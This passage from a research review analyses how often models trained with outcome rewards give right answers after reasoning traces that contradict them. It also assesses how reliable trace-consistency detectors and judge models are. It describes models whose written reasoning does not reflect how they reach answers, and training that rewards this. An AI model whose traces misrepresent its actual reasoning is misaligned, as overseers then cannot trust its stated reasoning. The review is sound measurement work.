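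The trained classifier needs only one pass through a small network per response and generates no text, so it uses little enough compute to score every response during training. The labels are the main expense. Cao and colleagues set the maximum input at 2,048 tokens, which suited responses of at most 1,024 tokens. ModernBERT can handle 8,192, but many reasoning models write longer traces than that. If the software cuts off the end of the input, it removes the conclusion, which is the most important part.

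*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) applies entailment more narrowly, scoring how strongly a trace entails the decision to answer or to refuse. The models answer from supplied documents and must refuse if the documents do not contain the answer. The score is meant to catch cases like one in which the trace concluded that the footballer with the most goals was "Josef Bican with 805 goals", but the final answer apologised that the search results contained nothing relevant.

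This works for the Bican case, but it covers only the decision whether to answer. If the trace had settled on Bican and the final answer had named another player, both would count as decisions to answer, and the score would not reflect the contradiction. Sim and colleagues give no accuracy figure for their entailment model, so it is hard to tell how many of the mismatches it reports are real.

### Re-answering tests

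If a trace leads to its answer, a model that starts from the same trace should give that answer again. Tests built on this idea need no external judge, but they depend on the model following the trace, and a contradictory response gives reason to doubt that it does.

Chen and colleagues avoid writing a new answer at all. They take the existing trace z and final answer a and compute how likely a second model, the reference model, would have been to write that answer:

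$$p = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \pi_\phi(a_i \mid x, z, a_{<i})$$

Here x is the question with its video, a_i is the i-th token of the answer, |a| is the answer's length in tokens, and π_φ is the probability under the reference model. If the reasoning derives −11, the reference model should assign the token "10" a low probability.

The reference model starts as a copy of the model in training and follows it slowly. Every ten steps, its weights become 99.5% of their old values plus 0.5% of the current model's. After 1,000 steps the starting weights still contribute about 61%, so a habit of ignoring the trace spreads to the reference model only gradually, unless the starting model already had the habit, in which case the reference model has it from the start.

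Chen and colleagues apply the test only to responses with above-average accuracy, which in practice means correct ones. They cap each likelihood at 0.95 and pass a response if its capped likelihood is no more than 0.01 below the group's mean. Suppose four correct responses have likelihoods of 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. After capping, the mean is 0.775, and only the last response fails, as it should. If the last value were 0.85, the mean would be 0.9125, and the responses at 0.90 and 0.85 would both fail although nothing suggests a contradiction. If all four responses were contradictory, at least one would still pass. A relative threshold can be good enough for assigning a bonus, but measuring how often contradictions occur requires a fixed threshold.

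Averaging the token probabilities can hide a contradiction when the answer is several tokens long. Suppose the answer is "(A) traffic cone", the trace supports the trailer, and the tokenizer splits the answer into five tokens. If the token that decides between the options has a probability of 0.02 and the other four are easy to predict, at 0.99 each, the average is still 0.80. Using the lowest token probability, or only the probability of the option letter, avoids this.

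The reference model also receives the video, so it may assign the answer a high likelihood regardless of the trace. Contradictions on easy questions therefore tend to go undetected. Running the test again without the trace would show how much the trace contributes to the likelihood. The basic test requires one pass through a second full-sized model and no text generation.

Huang and colleagues' method, ACRE, keeps the trace fixed, reorders the answer options and has the model choose again. The response passes if both choices have the same content. The second pass generates only an answer, and in one training run it raised the total from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours, or 24%. The test works only for multiple-choice questions.

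The shuffle test also fails many sound traces. Suppose a trace correctly argues that the cone is closer and ends "thus the answer is (C)". After the shuffle, the cone is option A and the trailer is option C. A model that follows the last line of the trace still picks C, so its choice changes from the cone to the trailer and the response fails. The original response had no contradiction, but the shuffle created one by changing what the letter refers to.

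Huang and colleagues themselves point to such endings as the reason for very low scores after supervised fine-tuning. Their results for three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model are as follows:

| Measure and benchmark | Fine-tuned | Then GRPO | Then ACRE instead of GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice after shuffle, TempCompass | 5.9% | 10.4% | 17.3% |
| Same choice after shuffle, VideoMME | 12.5% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
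| Same choice after shuffle, MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% | 74.6% |
| Judge finds trace and answer consistent, MMVU | 82.3% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

The last two rows cover the same benchmark. For the fine-tuned model, 68.6% of responses fail the shuffle test, but the judge flags only 17.7%. If both tests used the same responses, at least half of all responses failed the shuffle test even though the judge found no mismatch. GRPO makes the model look more consistent on the shuffle test but less consistent according to the judge. The shuffle score mostly reflects how much the model relies on letters, so 100% minus that score doesn't measure the rate of contradictions.

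Letter-copying may not fully explain the lowest scores. With four options and a uniformly random shuffle, a model that always copied the letter would still keep the same content a quarter of the time. The lowest scores are well below that, so the shuffle may deliberately move every option, or the models may also be failing in some other way.

The test can also miss contradictions. Cao and colleagues show a trace that concludes the trailer is closer, followed by the correct answer, the traffic cone. A model that ignores this trace and relies on the picture will choose the cone before and after the shuffle, so the contradictory response passes. Replacing option letters in the trace with their content before the shuffle would fix the false alarms but not these misses.

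**Truncation and resampling.** Wang and colleagues cut the trace at some point, add slight noise to the image and let the model finish the response several times. Their score depends on the number of different answers. With N continuations, |A| distinct answers among them, and a constant c that sets the scale, it is

$$r_{\text{con}} = \frac{c\,(N - |A|)}{N}$$

Four identical answers earn 0.75c and four different ones earn 0. The procedure never compares these answers with the original final answer. If the model derives −11 but boxes 10, and all four continuations end in −11, the contradictory response gets the top score. The method measures only how strongly a partial trace determines the final answer. It could detect contradictions if it also compared the most common new answer with the original.

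The position of the cut also matters. Wang and colleagues got the best accuracy when they kept 80% of the trace and drew four continuations. Varied answers are not very informative after an early cut, and a very late cut leaves the answers almost no room to vary. If each continuation is as long as the part it replaces, four of them add 4 × 20% = 80% to the text the model has to generate. That would make this the most computationally demanding of the re-answering tests, although Wang and colleagues call the extra computation negligible.

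### How well detectors agree with people

On the blind task, Ovalle and colleagues' two annotators picked the same answer in 80% of cases, for a kappa of 0.7. The automated reader matched the human consensus on 15 of 24 traces, or 62.5%, for a kappa of 0.53. With so few traces, the 95% confidence interval for the match rate runs from about 43% to 79%. These were also the easier traces, because Ovalle and colleagues left out those on which the annotators disagreed.

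The reader's nine errors on the 24 traces are hard to reconcile with the low inconsistency rates it found on the full dataset, which were below 14% for every model and language. If it misread more than a third of all traces, most of those errors should have appeared as mismatches. The 24 traces may have been unusually difficult. The reader may also tend to name the option the model chose where people would say "inconclusive", because it is instructed to infer the most likely answer even from weak support. In that case, the published rates are too low.

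Huang and colleagues had experts judge 50 responses per model on each of two benchmarks:

| Benchmark and rater | Fine-tuned | Then GRPO | Then ACRE instead of GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, GPT-4o-mini | 85.2% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| MathVista, experts | 88% | 82% | 90% |
| MMVU, GPT-4o-mini | 82.3% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| MMVU, experts | 86% | 82% | 86% |

The experts found slightly more consistency than the judge did in all six comparisons, so the judge may flag too many responses as inconsistent. But each expert figure has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The drop from 86% to 82% on MMVU is only two responses (43 versus 41), so the human check cannot confirm that GRPO made the model less consistent.

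These are overall rates, and two raters can report the same rate while flagging different responses. If a person and a judge each flag 25 of 100 responses but have none in common, their rates match even though the judge missed every contradiction the person found. A validation should therefore report how often the judge and people agree on individual responses, with separate figures for responses that people call consistent and those they call inconsistent.

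Wang and colleagues ran a larger comparison with the same weakness. They took 100 correct answers from each of six benchmarks and counted how many had unfaithful reasoning, meaning reasoning that did not fit the published solution. Human raters counted an average of 25.0 cases per benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini 22.0, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 23.0. These averages are close, but the counts for individual benchmarks differ more. On MathVision, people counted 64 cases and o3-mini 55, while on MMMU people counted 30 and o3-mini 35. The differences across the six benchmarks imply that o3-mini disagreed with the human raters on at least 28 of the 600 responses, and the true number could be much higher. This definition of unfaithful reasoning also includes wrong arguments that agree with their answers, so even perfect agreement between raters would be weak evidence that a model can detect contradictions.

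The 587 examples from Ikram and colleagues avoid these problems, since each has a known target answer and the score counts individual matches. But they come from simulated student work, not from models trained with outcome rewards. A team measuring how well its detector works on its own data will have to label some of that data by hand.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The test set for the ModernBERT classifier was about half inconsistent, as one can work out from its accuracy and its two rates of correct decisions. Real data usually contains far fewer contradictions, and this changes what a flag is worth. Suppose 14% of responses are truly contradictory and the classifier performs as it did in mathematics, catching 75.7% of them and passing 86.1% of the consistent ones. Out of 1,000 responses:

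| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 106 | 34 | 140 |
| Consistent | 120 | 740 | 860 |
| Total | 226 | 774 | 1,000 |

The detector flags about 22.5% of the responses, but only 106 of the 226 flags (47%) are correct. Its accuracy is 84.6%, slightly below the 86% it would get by never flagging anything. Treating the flagged share as the true rate of contradictions would overstate that rate by more than half.

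The rarer contradictions are, the less a flag means. For the same classifier:

| True share of contradictions | Flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.8% | 84% |
| 14% | 22.6% | 47% |
| 5% | 17.0% | 22% |
| 1% | 14.5% | 5% |

The detector would flag 13.9% of responses even if none contained contradictions. A detector with the rates from visual puzzles would do much better. If 14% of responses were truly contradictory, 84% of its flags would be correct. The flagged share can still be useful for comparing two models if the detector makes errors at the same rate on both.

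### Recovering the true rate

The flagged share mixes correct flags and false ones in known proportions, so one can work backwards. Let θ be the true share of contradictions, r the detector's recall (the fraction of contradictory responses it flags) and s its specificity (the fraction of consistent responses it passes). The flagged share f is then

$$f = r\theta + (1 - s)(1 - \theta)$$

and solving for θ gives

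$$\theta = \frac{f + s - 1}{r + s - 1}$$

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the example, f is 0.2255, so θ = (0.2255 + 0.861 − 1) / (0.757 + 0.861 − 1) = 0.0865 / 0.618, or 14%.

The formula assumes that r and s are the same on the new data as on the data used to measure them. Cao and colleagues' results show that this assumption is risky across domains. Using the puzzle rates on the mathematics data would turn the same 22.55% flag rate into an estimate of 20.7%. The rates may also differ between right and wrong answers, as they do for a blind reader that repairs faulty traces. An estimate of the rewarded-contradiction share therefore needs r and s measured only on responses with correct final answers.

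The reference labels also have to be right. The ModernBERT figures are measured against GPT-5's labels, so the corrected rate is the rate GPT-5 would have produced. If GPT-5 flags too many late corrections, the formula does not remove that error.

Small validation sets also make the estimate of θ imprecise, because the formula magnifies their uncertainty. If a team measures the specificity of 86.1% on 100 consistent traces, the true value could easily lie between 79% and 93%, which puts the estimate of θ anywhere from about 3% to 23%. With 1,000 consistent traces, the range narrows to about 11% to 17%, not counting uncertainty in the recall. If the flagged share falls below 1 − s, the estimate is negative, which means that either the true rate is too low for the detector to measure or s is wrong for these data.

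A team that labels some of the new data doesn't need to take r and s from elsewhere. It can run the detector on everything, then have people label 200 random responses from the flagged group and 200 from the passed group. In the example, they would find contradictions in about 47% of the first sample and 4.4% of the second. Weighting by the size of each group gives 0.2255 × 47% + 0.7745 × 4.4% = 14%, with a margin of about 2.7 percentage points. Labelling 400 random responses without the detector would give a margin of 3.4 points, so a detector with these error rates adds little to a few days of careful reading when the goal is to estimate a rate. It is more useful for finding individual cases, because reading only the flagged quarter of the data would find three quarters of the contradictions.

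## How often reinforcement learning rewards contradictory traces

After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), between 2% and 23% of a model's correct answers follow a trace that does not support them. Before training, the range for the same models was 3% to 14%. The share rose in three of the five runs measured at both stages and fell in the other two. All of these figures come from open models with about 7 billion parameters, most of which answer questions about images or video.

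Hardly any studies directly report the share of rewarded answers that have contradictory reasoning, but several give enough data to calculate it. Each cell below is the percentage of responses that are correct but inconsistent, divided by the percentage that are correct.

| Study and test | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, five image benchmarks, trained on ViRL | 1.7 / 49.0 = 3.5% | 6.2 / 53.6 = 11.6% |
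| Same benchmarks, second result for ViRL | 1.92 / 49.12 = 3.9% | 3.00 / 52.88 = 5.7% |
| Same benchmarks, trained on GSM8K | 1.92 / 49.12 = 3.9% | 1.24 / 51.96 = 2.4% |
| Lin and colleagues, law | 0.8 / 29.3 = 2.7% | 13.5 / 58.5 = 23.1% |
| Lin and colleagues, medicine | 6.9 / 49.4 = 14.0% | 5.8 / 63.6 = 9.1% |
| Cao and colleagues, MathVision | no figure | 1.48 / 10.56 = 14.0% |
| Cao and colleagues, PuzzleVQA | no figure | 12.90 / 75.45 = 17.1% |
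| Huang and colleagues, MMVU | no figure | 2.5 / 62.9 = 4.0% |

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which reads images and text, for two epochs on a collection of image questions called ViRL. They tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, and a judge model checked whether the trace's conclusion matched the boxed answer. Converted to counts, their results are 1,226 right answers before training, 44 of them with traces that didn't match, and 1,339 afterwards, 155 of them mismatched. Training added 113 right answers, but the number with matching traces rose only from 1,182 to 1,184.

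The second ViRL result in the table comes from the same paper's comparison of training datasets. That run starts from the same model but ends at half the share, and the paper does not explain the difference. A single run is evidently weak evidence for the exact size of the effect.

Lin and colleagues trained a text model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on Chinese judicial exam questions and, separately, on US medical licensing exam questions. They used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether the options endorsed in each trace matched the final answer. In law, 285 of the 1,236 right answers and 365 of the 878 wrong answers did not match their traces, so 44% of the inconsistent responses were right. If a trace supports one wrong option out of four, a random switch to another option is right only a third of the time. However, many of these traces accepted several options, and the final answer named only some of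 them. If a trace narrows four options to two, a random pick between them is right half the time, so the 44% figure does not prove that the model reached the right answer through a process that the trace does not show.

Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B separately for each type of task, used GPT-5 as the judge, and counted inconclusive traces as inconsistent. They published the full breakdown by correctness and consistency for only two benchmarks, but the shares for other benchmarks can be estimated from the accuracy among consistent responses. On AlgoPuzzleVQA, a set of algorithmic puzzles, 87.46% of responses were consistent and 32.17% of those were right, so 28.1% of all responses were both consistent and right. Total accuracy was 31.28%, so about 3.1% of all responses, or 10% of the right ones, were right but inconsistent. The same calculation gives about 5% on CVBench, a test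 of visual perception, and under 1% on MathVista. These estimates are rough. For PuzzleVQA the method gives 17.6%, close to the 17.1% in the table, but for MathVision, where the paper's figures conflict, it gives a negative number.

Nearly all these rates come from test questions, whereas the reward is applied to responses sampled during training. Jia and colleagues also checked 500 training responses per checkpoint. On ViRL, between 2.4% and 5.6% of them were inconsistent and still scored above 0.5. If about half of all responses earned the reward, that is 5% to 11% of the rewarded ones, in line with the test results. Other studies may understate the rate in training, because more random sampling probably produces more contradictions between trace and answer. Huang and colleagues, for example, tested at a sampling temperature of 0.01, which makes the output almost deterministic, while Lin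 and colleagues sampled their training responses at 1.0.

### Why the overall inconsistency rate is a poor guide

Papers usually headline the inconsistency rate over all responses. It does not convert into a rewarded share by any fixed factor, because the fraction of inconsistent responses that end in a right answer varies so much:

| Study and test, after RLVR | Inconsistent responses | Of these, right | Rewarded-contradiction share |
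|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, MMVU | 20.9% | 12% | 4.0% |
| Lin and colleagues, medicine | 18.7% | 31% | 9.1% |
| Jia and colleagues, trained on ViRL | 19.2% | 32% | 11.6% |
| Lin and colleagues, law | 30.7% | 44% | 23.1% |
| Cao and colleagues, PuzzleVQA | 16.5% | 78% | 17.1% |

PuzzleVQA has the lowest inconsistency rate in this table and the second-highest rewarded share. Its traces are often short and may never name an option. The model was about as accurate after an inconsistent trace (78%) as after a consistent one (75%). The most likely explanation is that the model got the answer directly from the picture and the trace contributed little.

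MMVU, a benchmark of expert-level questions about videos, shows the opposite pattern. For Video-R1-7B, Huang and colleagues found sound reasoning followed by a wrong answer in 18.4% of responses and flawed reasoning followed by a right answer in 2.5%. Overall, 37.1% of answers were wrong, so about half of the wrong answers followed sound reasoning. If training responses follow the same pattern, an outcome reward would penalise sound traces about seven times as often as it rewarded flawed ones. Only about 4% of rewarded responses would have flawed reasoning, but that figure excludes the penalised sound traces, which make up most of the mismatches between reasoning and reward.

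In medicine, the overall inconsistency rate of Lin and colleagues' model rose from 11.3% to 18.7% during training, while the rate among rewarded answers fell from 14.0% to 9.1%. All of the increase was among wrong answers, where inconsistency rose from about 9% to 35%.

For some studies no conversion is possible. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on questions about first-person videos of everyday activities, and GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer in 57.9% of cases. That leaves 42.1% inconsistent. Let I be the inconsistency rate and A the accuracy. The rewarded share s must then satisfy

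$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{I - (1 - A)}{A}\right) \le s \le \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{I}{A}\right)$$

Average accuracy over the three test sets was about 51%, so s could be anything from 0 to 83%. The overall rate of 42.1% is the highest among 7-billion-parameter models that were trained on their own task and have a usable figure, but it was measured under the strictest rule, which also counts thin arguments as failures.

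### What happens as training continues

Jia and colleagues measured checkpoints throughout their main ViRL run. The overall inconsistency rate rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140, and the correct-but-inconsistent rate rose from 2% to 6% over the full run. Reliability-conditioned accuracy, which counts only right answers with a consistent trace, peaked at about 51.2% between steps 20 and 30 and then fell to 47.4%, while ordinary accuracy kept improving, from 51% to 54%. Choosing a checkpoint by ordinary accuracy would therefore have meant picking a late one, with reliability-conditioned accuracy almost four points below its peak.

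The share of inconsistent traces from Lin and colleagues' law model rose from 7% to 31%. Most of the increase came from traces in which the model accepted too many options or gave a final answer unrelated to the option it had settled on. Traces in which it rejected every option became only slightly more common.

Cao and colleagues compared early, middle and late checkpoints of four models, using the roughly 719,000 training responses that GPT-5 had labelled. They report that inconsistency lasted throughout training and often grew. They had no measurement from before training, so the results do not show how much of the inconsistency reinforcement learning caused. Among inconsistent responses, the final answer was right more often than the answer the trace implied. Departing from the trace in these responses was therefore rewarded more often than following it would have been, so training could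 strengthen the tendency.

A habit of this kind should also appear in wrong answers, which receive no reward, and it does. In Jia and colleagues' breakdown by question type, 78 of the 1,272 wrong answers (6%) were inconsistent before training, compared with 326 of 1,161 (28%) afterwards. Little of this increase could have come from training fixing the easy questions and leaving the hard ones, on which the model had always been inconsistent. The number of wrong answers fell by only 111, and even if all of those had been consistent, the rate among the rest would have risen only to 6.7%.

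Chen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to GRPO's penalty for departing from a reference model. They think that because the trace is much longer than the answer, the penalty mostly constrains the trace and leaves the answer free to change. In one of their examples, the trained model begins with the same reasoning steps as the original model and suggests moving the ball to the golf tee, but then answers "hit ball with club". Removing the penalty raised consistency from 57.9% to 70.0%, and accuracy improved on all three test sets.

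This can explain only part of the inconsistency, because 30% of responses remained inconsistent without the penalty. Lin and colleagues' law model became far more inconsistent even though its penalty weight was only 0.001, compared with 0.01 in Jia and colleagues' runs.

### Answer format and training data

Multiple choice makes it easy to be right by luck, so one would expect more rewarded contradictions there than on open questions. Jia and colleagues' results for the two formats agree with this:

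| Question type | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 47 of 1,030 right answers (4.6%) | 139 of 1,111 (12.5%) |
| Open-ended | 1 of 198 right answers (0.5%) | 16 of 228 (7.0%) |

Luck cannot explain every correct answer with an inconsistent trace, though. Random guesses are almost never right on open-ended questions, yet after training, one in fourteen correct answers to these questions came with an inconsistent trace. Some of these may be judging errors, for instance where the model corrected itself late and the judge missed it. In the others, the model must have reached the answer some other way. The open-ended questions also come almost entirely from two mathematics benchmarks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of question format.

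Lin and colleagues instead varied the training format, training the same model once on multiple-choice questions and once on open-ended ones, where the reward required an exact match with the reference text. The law model trained on open questions was inconsistent in 9.4% of responses, compared with 30.7% for the multiple-choice version and 7.7% for the untrained model. This is weak evidence for open questions, because the model's rate of right and consistent answers fell from 28.5% before training to 25.6% after it, and a model that has barely improved has also had little opportunity to learn inconsistent reasoning.

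Open-answer training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is a better counterexample because it did raise accuracy. When Jia and colleagues trained on it with the same outcome reward, accuracy on the five image benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 52.0%. Overall inconsistency fell from 5.0% to 3.4%, and the rewarded-contradiction share fell from 3.9% to 2.4%. In the training samples, the judge flagged at most two in 500 responses (0.4%) as inconsistent, and at most one in 500 was both inconsistent and highly scored.

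So outcome rewards do not always increase contradictions, but it is much less clear which feature of GSM8K prevented them. The problems have no images and are not multiple-choice. They are also probably easy for a model of this size, which leaves few traces with flawed reasoning that could reach the correct answer by luck. Jia and colleagues warn that the comparison does not isolate the effect of images. The rate may be higher in training on hard open-ended mathematics.

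A trained model can be even more inconsistent on questions unlike those it was trained on. Lin and colleagues built new law questions by recombining options from different exam questions, so that the model had to judge each statement separately. The untrained model was about as inconsistent on these as on the originals, at 8.0%, but the trained model's rate rose from 30.7% on the originals to 44.6% on the new questions. The options in an original question are often related, and recognising one can be enough to answer the question. The trained model may have come to rely on such clues, which did not appear in its traces.

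### Task and model size

Even with the same model and judge, the rewarded share varies threefold between benchmarks. After Jia and colleagues' main ViRL run, it was 20.3% on MathVision, 13.6% on MMMU, 12.8% on WeMath, 10.4% on MMMU-Pro and 6.3% on MathVista. MathVision had the lowest accuracy of the five (28.6%) and MathVista the highest (75.6%), which suggests that difficulty matters, though WeMath was the second easiest and had a higher share than MMMU-Pro.

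Cao and colleagues give overall inconsistency rates for four models after standard RLVR:

| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (visual perception) | 17.8% | 9.6% | 10.4% | 8.1% |
| MathVision | 47.0% | 10.8% | 25.5% | 15.8% |
| MathVista | 74.9% | 16.1% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| PuzzleVQA | 100% | 30.2% | 32.7% | 16.3% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 96.6% | 16.5% | 31.5% | 12.5% |

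Within each family, the larger model was more consistent on every benchmark. Visual perception had the lowest rate for three of the four models, probably because the answer often follows directly from one observation. The rule on inconclusive traces inflates some of the other figures, especially the 100% for the smallest model.

Other studies make the effect of model size less certain. Jia and colleagues found a lower correct-but-inconsistent rate at 7 billion parameters than at 3 billion, but outcome-only training increased it at both sizes. In the untrained text models that Lin and colleagues tested, the rewarded share fell from 9.3% at 3 billion parameters to 2.7% at 7 billion in law, but rose from 9.2% to 14.0% in medicine.

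Figures for much larger models are scarce. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-4o for comparison. It answered 39.9% of the law questions correctly, and 39.5% correctly with a consistent trace, so 1.0% of its correct answers had inconsistent traces. It got most of these questions wrong, so low accuracy alone does not produce contradictions. Its medical results cannot be used because they imply that 3.3% of responses were correct but inconsistent, while the reported inconsistency rate over all responses is only 0.8%. None of these studies tested a 2026 frontier reasoning model, so there is no sound basis for applying the rates from 7-billion-parameter models to one.

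### Text models without further training

Ovalle and colleagues tested six released text models on multiple-choice questions in six languages, mostly about history, politics and global facts. Five of the six have between 32 and 72 billion parameters, counting Qwen3-32B twice because the study covers two of its modes. The researchers did no training of their own, but the developers had already tuned all the models to follow instructions, in some cases probably with reinforcement learning. A blind reader, Llama 4 Scout, inferred the answer from each trace. The study reports inconsistency separately for right and wrong answers, and the rate for right answers is the rewarded-contradiction share itself:

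| Language | Right answers, lowest to highest model | Wrong answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6–2.0% | 3.4–12.9% |
| Spanish | 0.7–2.4% | 8.1–17.1% |
| Ukrainian | 0.7–1.9% | 9.0–20.6% |
| Arabic | 0.9–2.1% | 13.3–21.8% |
| Hindi | 1.0–2.7% | 11.6–27.0% |
| Korean | 6.3–8.9% | 18.0–28.1% |

These shares are low even though every question had four options, so multiple choice alone does not produce many rewarded contradictions. The models answered 87% to 89% of the English questions correctly, and a model that can already answer correctly seldom has to depart from its trace. The blind reader may also have missed some contradictions by repairing faulty traces.

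Ovalle and colleagues emphasise that languages in non-Latin scripts had at least twice as much inconsistency overall as English and Spanish. Among right answers, this is true only of Korean. Ukrainian, Arabic and Hindi are close to Spanish, and their higher overall rates come from wrong answers. The overall difference between scripts is therefore unsuitable for estimating how many contradictions an outcome label would let through.

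The six Korean rates look odd because they lie within three points of one another, and even the lowest is more than twice the highest rate in any other language. If the models reasoned badly in Korean, their rates would probably differ more, as they do in relative terms in other languages. A cause shared by all the models, such as faulty translation, is at least as likely. The reader saw English translations of the traces, and a native speaker checked only Spanish translations. If the Korean translations garbled some conclusions, they would add a similar number of false mismatches for every model.

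More written reasoning helped somewhat. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without an extended thinking phase. The share fell with extended thinking from 1.2% to 0.6% in English and from 7.3% to 6.3% in Korean. It also fell in Spanish and Arabic but rose slightly in Hindi and Ukrainian. Model size made no clear difference in this range. Qwen2.5 had a higher share at 72 billion parameters than at 32 billion in every language except Korean.

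### Does RLVR improve the reasoning behind right answers?

Rising contradiction rates seem to suggest that RLVR makes reasoning worse. The case for the opposite view is that outcome rewards should favour sound reasoning on average. The number of right answers with a consistent trace did in fact rise in every run with figures for both stages, though in one of them by a negligible amount:

| Run | Accuracy | Right and consistent |
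|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, trained on ViRL | 49.0% → 53.6% | 47.3% → 47.4% |
| Second result for ViRL | 49.1% → 52.9% | 47.2% → 49.9% |
| Trained on GSM8K | 49.1% → 52.0% | 47.2% → 50.7% |
| Lin and colleagues, law | 29.3% → 58.5% | 28.5% → 45.0% |
| Lin and colleagues, medicine | 49.4% → 63.6% | 42.5% → 57.8% |

Contradictions increased most in law, but the model also gave far more right answers with a matching trace than before. Both claims about RLVR can therefore be true of the same model. The training helps someone who needs more usable answers, but it is a problem for someone who relies on the traces, because the share of right answers with a matching trace fell from 97% to 77%.

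A matching trace can still be wrong, so these figures do not show whether the reasoning improved. Chen, He and Zhao (2026) come closer to measuring this in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*. They trained small text models on open-answer mathematics and had GPT-5-mini rate the reasoning behind right answers from 0 to 5. They focused on hard problems, defined as those with an initial success rate below 10%. The model learned some of these during training. The paper calls a hard problem unlearnable if the model occasionally found the right answer, and so received reward, but its success rate was still below 10% at the end of training.

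For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, 26% of the hard problems were learnable and 30% were unlearnable. On nearly all the rest, either it never produced a correct answer or its results differed between training runs. For two models with 3 billion parameters, 17% and 22% of the hard problems were unlearnable.

The quality ratings, which come from Qwen2.5-0.5B, support both sides of the dispute. The reasoning behind right answers improved substantially early in training on learnable problems, but it started out worse on unlearnable ones and stayed poor for many of them, so the gap widened. An average over all right answers could easily show an improvement, because the problems a model learns supply many more right answers than the problems it doesn't learn.

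One of the traces rated poor answers a problem that asks for the volume of a three-dimensional region in which no coordinate may be negative. The trace describes the region as a square, gives it corners with negative coordinates, calculates an area of 256 and multiplies by 1/8 to get 32, which is the correct answer. The trace conflicts with the problem and with its own opening analysis. These conflicts can lower its rating, but a consistency check would pass it because its conclusion matches its boxed answer. Low contradiction rates in open-answer mathematics can therefore coexist with many rewarded traces whose reasoning is nonsense.

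GRPO also gives unusually large advantages to rare successes on hard problems. Chen, He and Zhao drop every group in which all answers are right or all are wrong, as many current pipelines do. As the model learns to solve the easier problems, more groups contain only right answers and are dropped, so groups with one lucky success may make up a growing share of those that remain.

The gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained when Chen, He and Zhao gave both the same amount of positive reward. They did this by fixing every group at one right and seven wrong responses, reusing earlier right answers where necessary. The gap also remained when they relaxed the limit on update size, removed the penalty for departing from the reference model, sampled 64 responses per problem, or first fine-tuned on correct solutions from another model. Training only on easy and learnable problems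 did not improve the reasoning on the unlearnable ones either.

They attribute this to the model representing these problems badly from the start. For each problem they computed the gradient, the direction in which its right answers would push the model's weights. The gradients of easy problems pointed in similar directions, so learning one helped with the others. The gradients of unlearnable problems had little in common with those of the rest of the data or with each other. Even when GPT-5 wrote new problems intended to need the same solution strategy, their gradients often pointed in a different direction. This evidence is correlational and comes from small models, and a single judge model supplied the quality ratings. But it fits the mixed findings on contradictions. Outcome rewards seem to improve reasoning when the model already has a partly working method, but when it has none, they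 can keep rewarding right answers without improving the reasoning behind them.

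## Contradictions in preference pairs and in models that judge them

A response sampled during reinforcement learning affects an update or two before the pipeline discards it. A preference pair stays in a file that developers may use to train many models. Contradictions in stored pairs therefore last longer, but they are easier to remove because a team has time to check the file.

### Pairs built from right and wrong answers

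When a program labels traces as chosen or rejected by whether the final answer is correct, the worst pairs are those in which the chosen trace is contradictory and the rejected trace is sound until a mistake in the last line.

How often this happens depends on two shares. Let c be the share of right answers that follow a contradictory trace, and u the share of wrong answers that follow sound reasoning. If the program draws both sides at random, there are four kinds of pair:

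| Chosen trace | Rejected trace | Share of pairs | With c = 4%, u = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| consistent | flawed | (1 − c)(1 − u) | 48% |
| consistent | sound, slip at the end | (1 − c)u | 48% |
| contradictory | flawed | c(1 − u) | 2% |
| contradictory | sound, slip at the end | cu | 2% |

The values in the last column are roughly what Huang and colleagues found for Video-R1-7B on MMVU. Only 2% of pairs built from such responses would be fully reversed, but half of them would reject sound reasoning. A team that checks only the chosen responses would miss most of the damage. (A value of 50% for u is probably high. It comes from one multiple-choice video benchmark.)

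Pairing also repeats some responses. Pang and colleagues formed ten pairs per problem from 30 sampled solutions. If only one of the 30 is right, it is the chosen response in all ten pairs, and a rare right answer to a hard problem is more likely than other right answers to be luck. Suppose 900 problems have 15 right solutions each, 4% of them contradictory, and 100 hard problems have one right solution each, half of them contradictory. Then 590 of the 13,600 right solutions, or 4.3%, are contradictory, but 860 of the 10,000 pairs, or 8.6%, have a contradictory chosen response. An audit should therefore sample pairs rather than individual responses.

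A search for published counts of contradictory chosen traces in public preference sets found none, though some may exist. A team can estimate the number for its own data in a few days:

1. Pick 400 problems at random and one pair from each. Several pairs from one problem often share a response, so they add little information. If problems differ in their number of pairs, weight each result by that number.
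2. For each of the two traces, write down the implied answer without looking at the final answer.
3. Compare the implied answers with the final answers, and count the chosen and rejected sides separately.

If 40 of the 400 chosen traces are contradictory, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% margin of about three percentage points. A set of 10,000 pairs would then contain roughly 700 to 1,300 contradictory chosen traces. If none of the 400 is contradictory, the true share is probably below 0.75%.

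This procedure needs a task with a definite final answer. Many preference datasets have none, because people just said which of two emails or explanations they liked better. But a model trained to predict those choices gives a definite answer, and it can contradict itself.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

In outcome-only training, a generative reward model writes a critique of two responses and gives a verdict, A or B. It receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human label, so a random guess is rewarded half the time.

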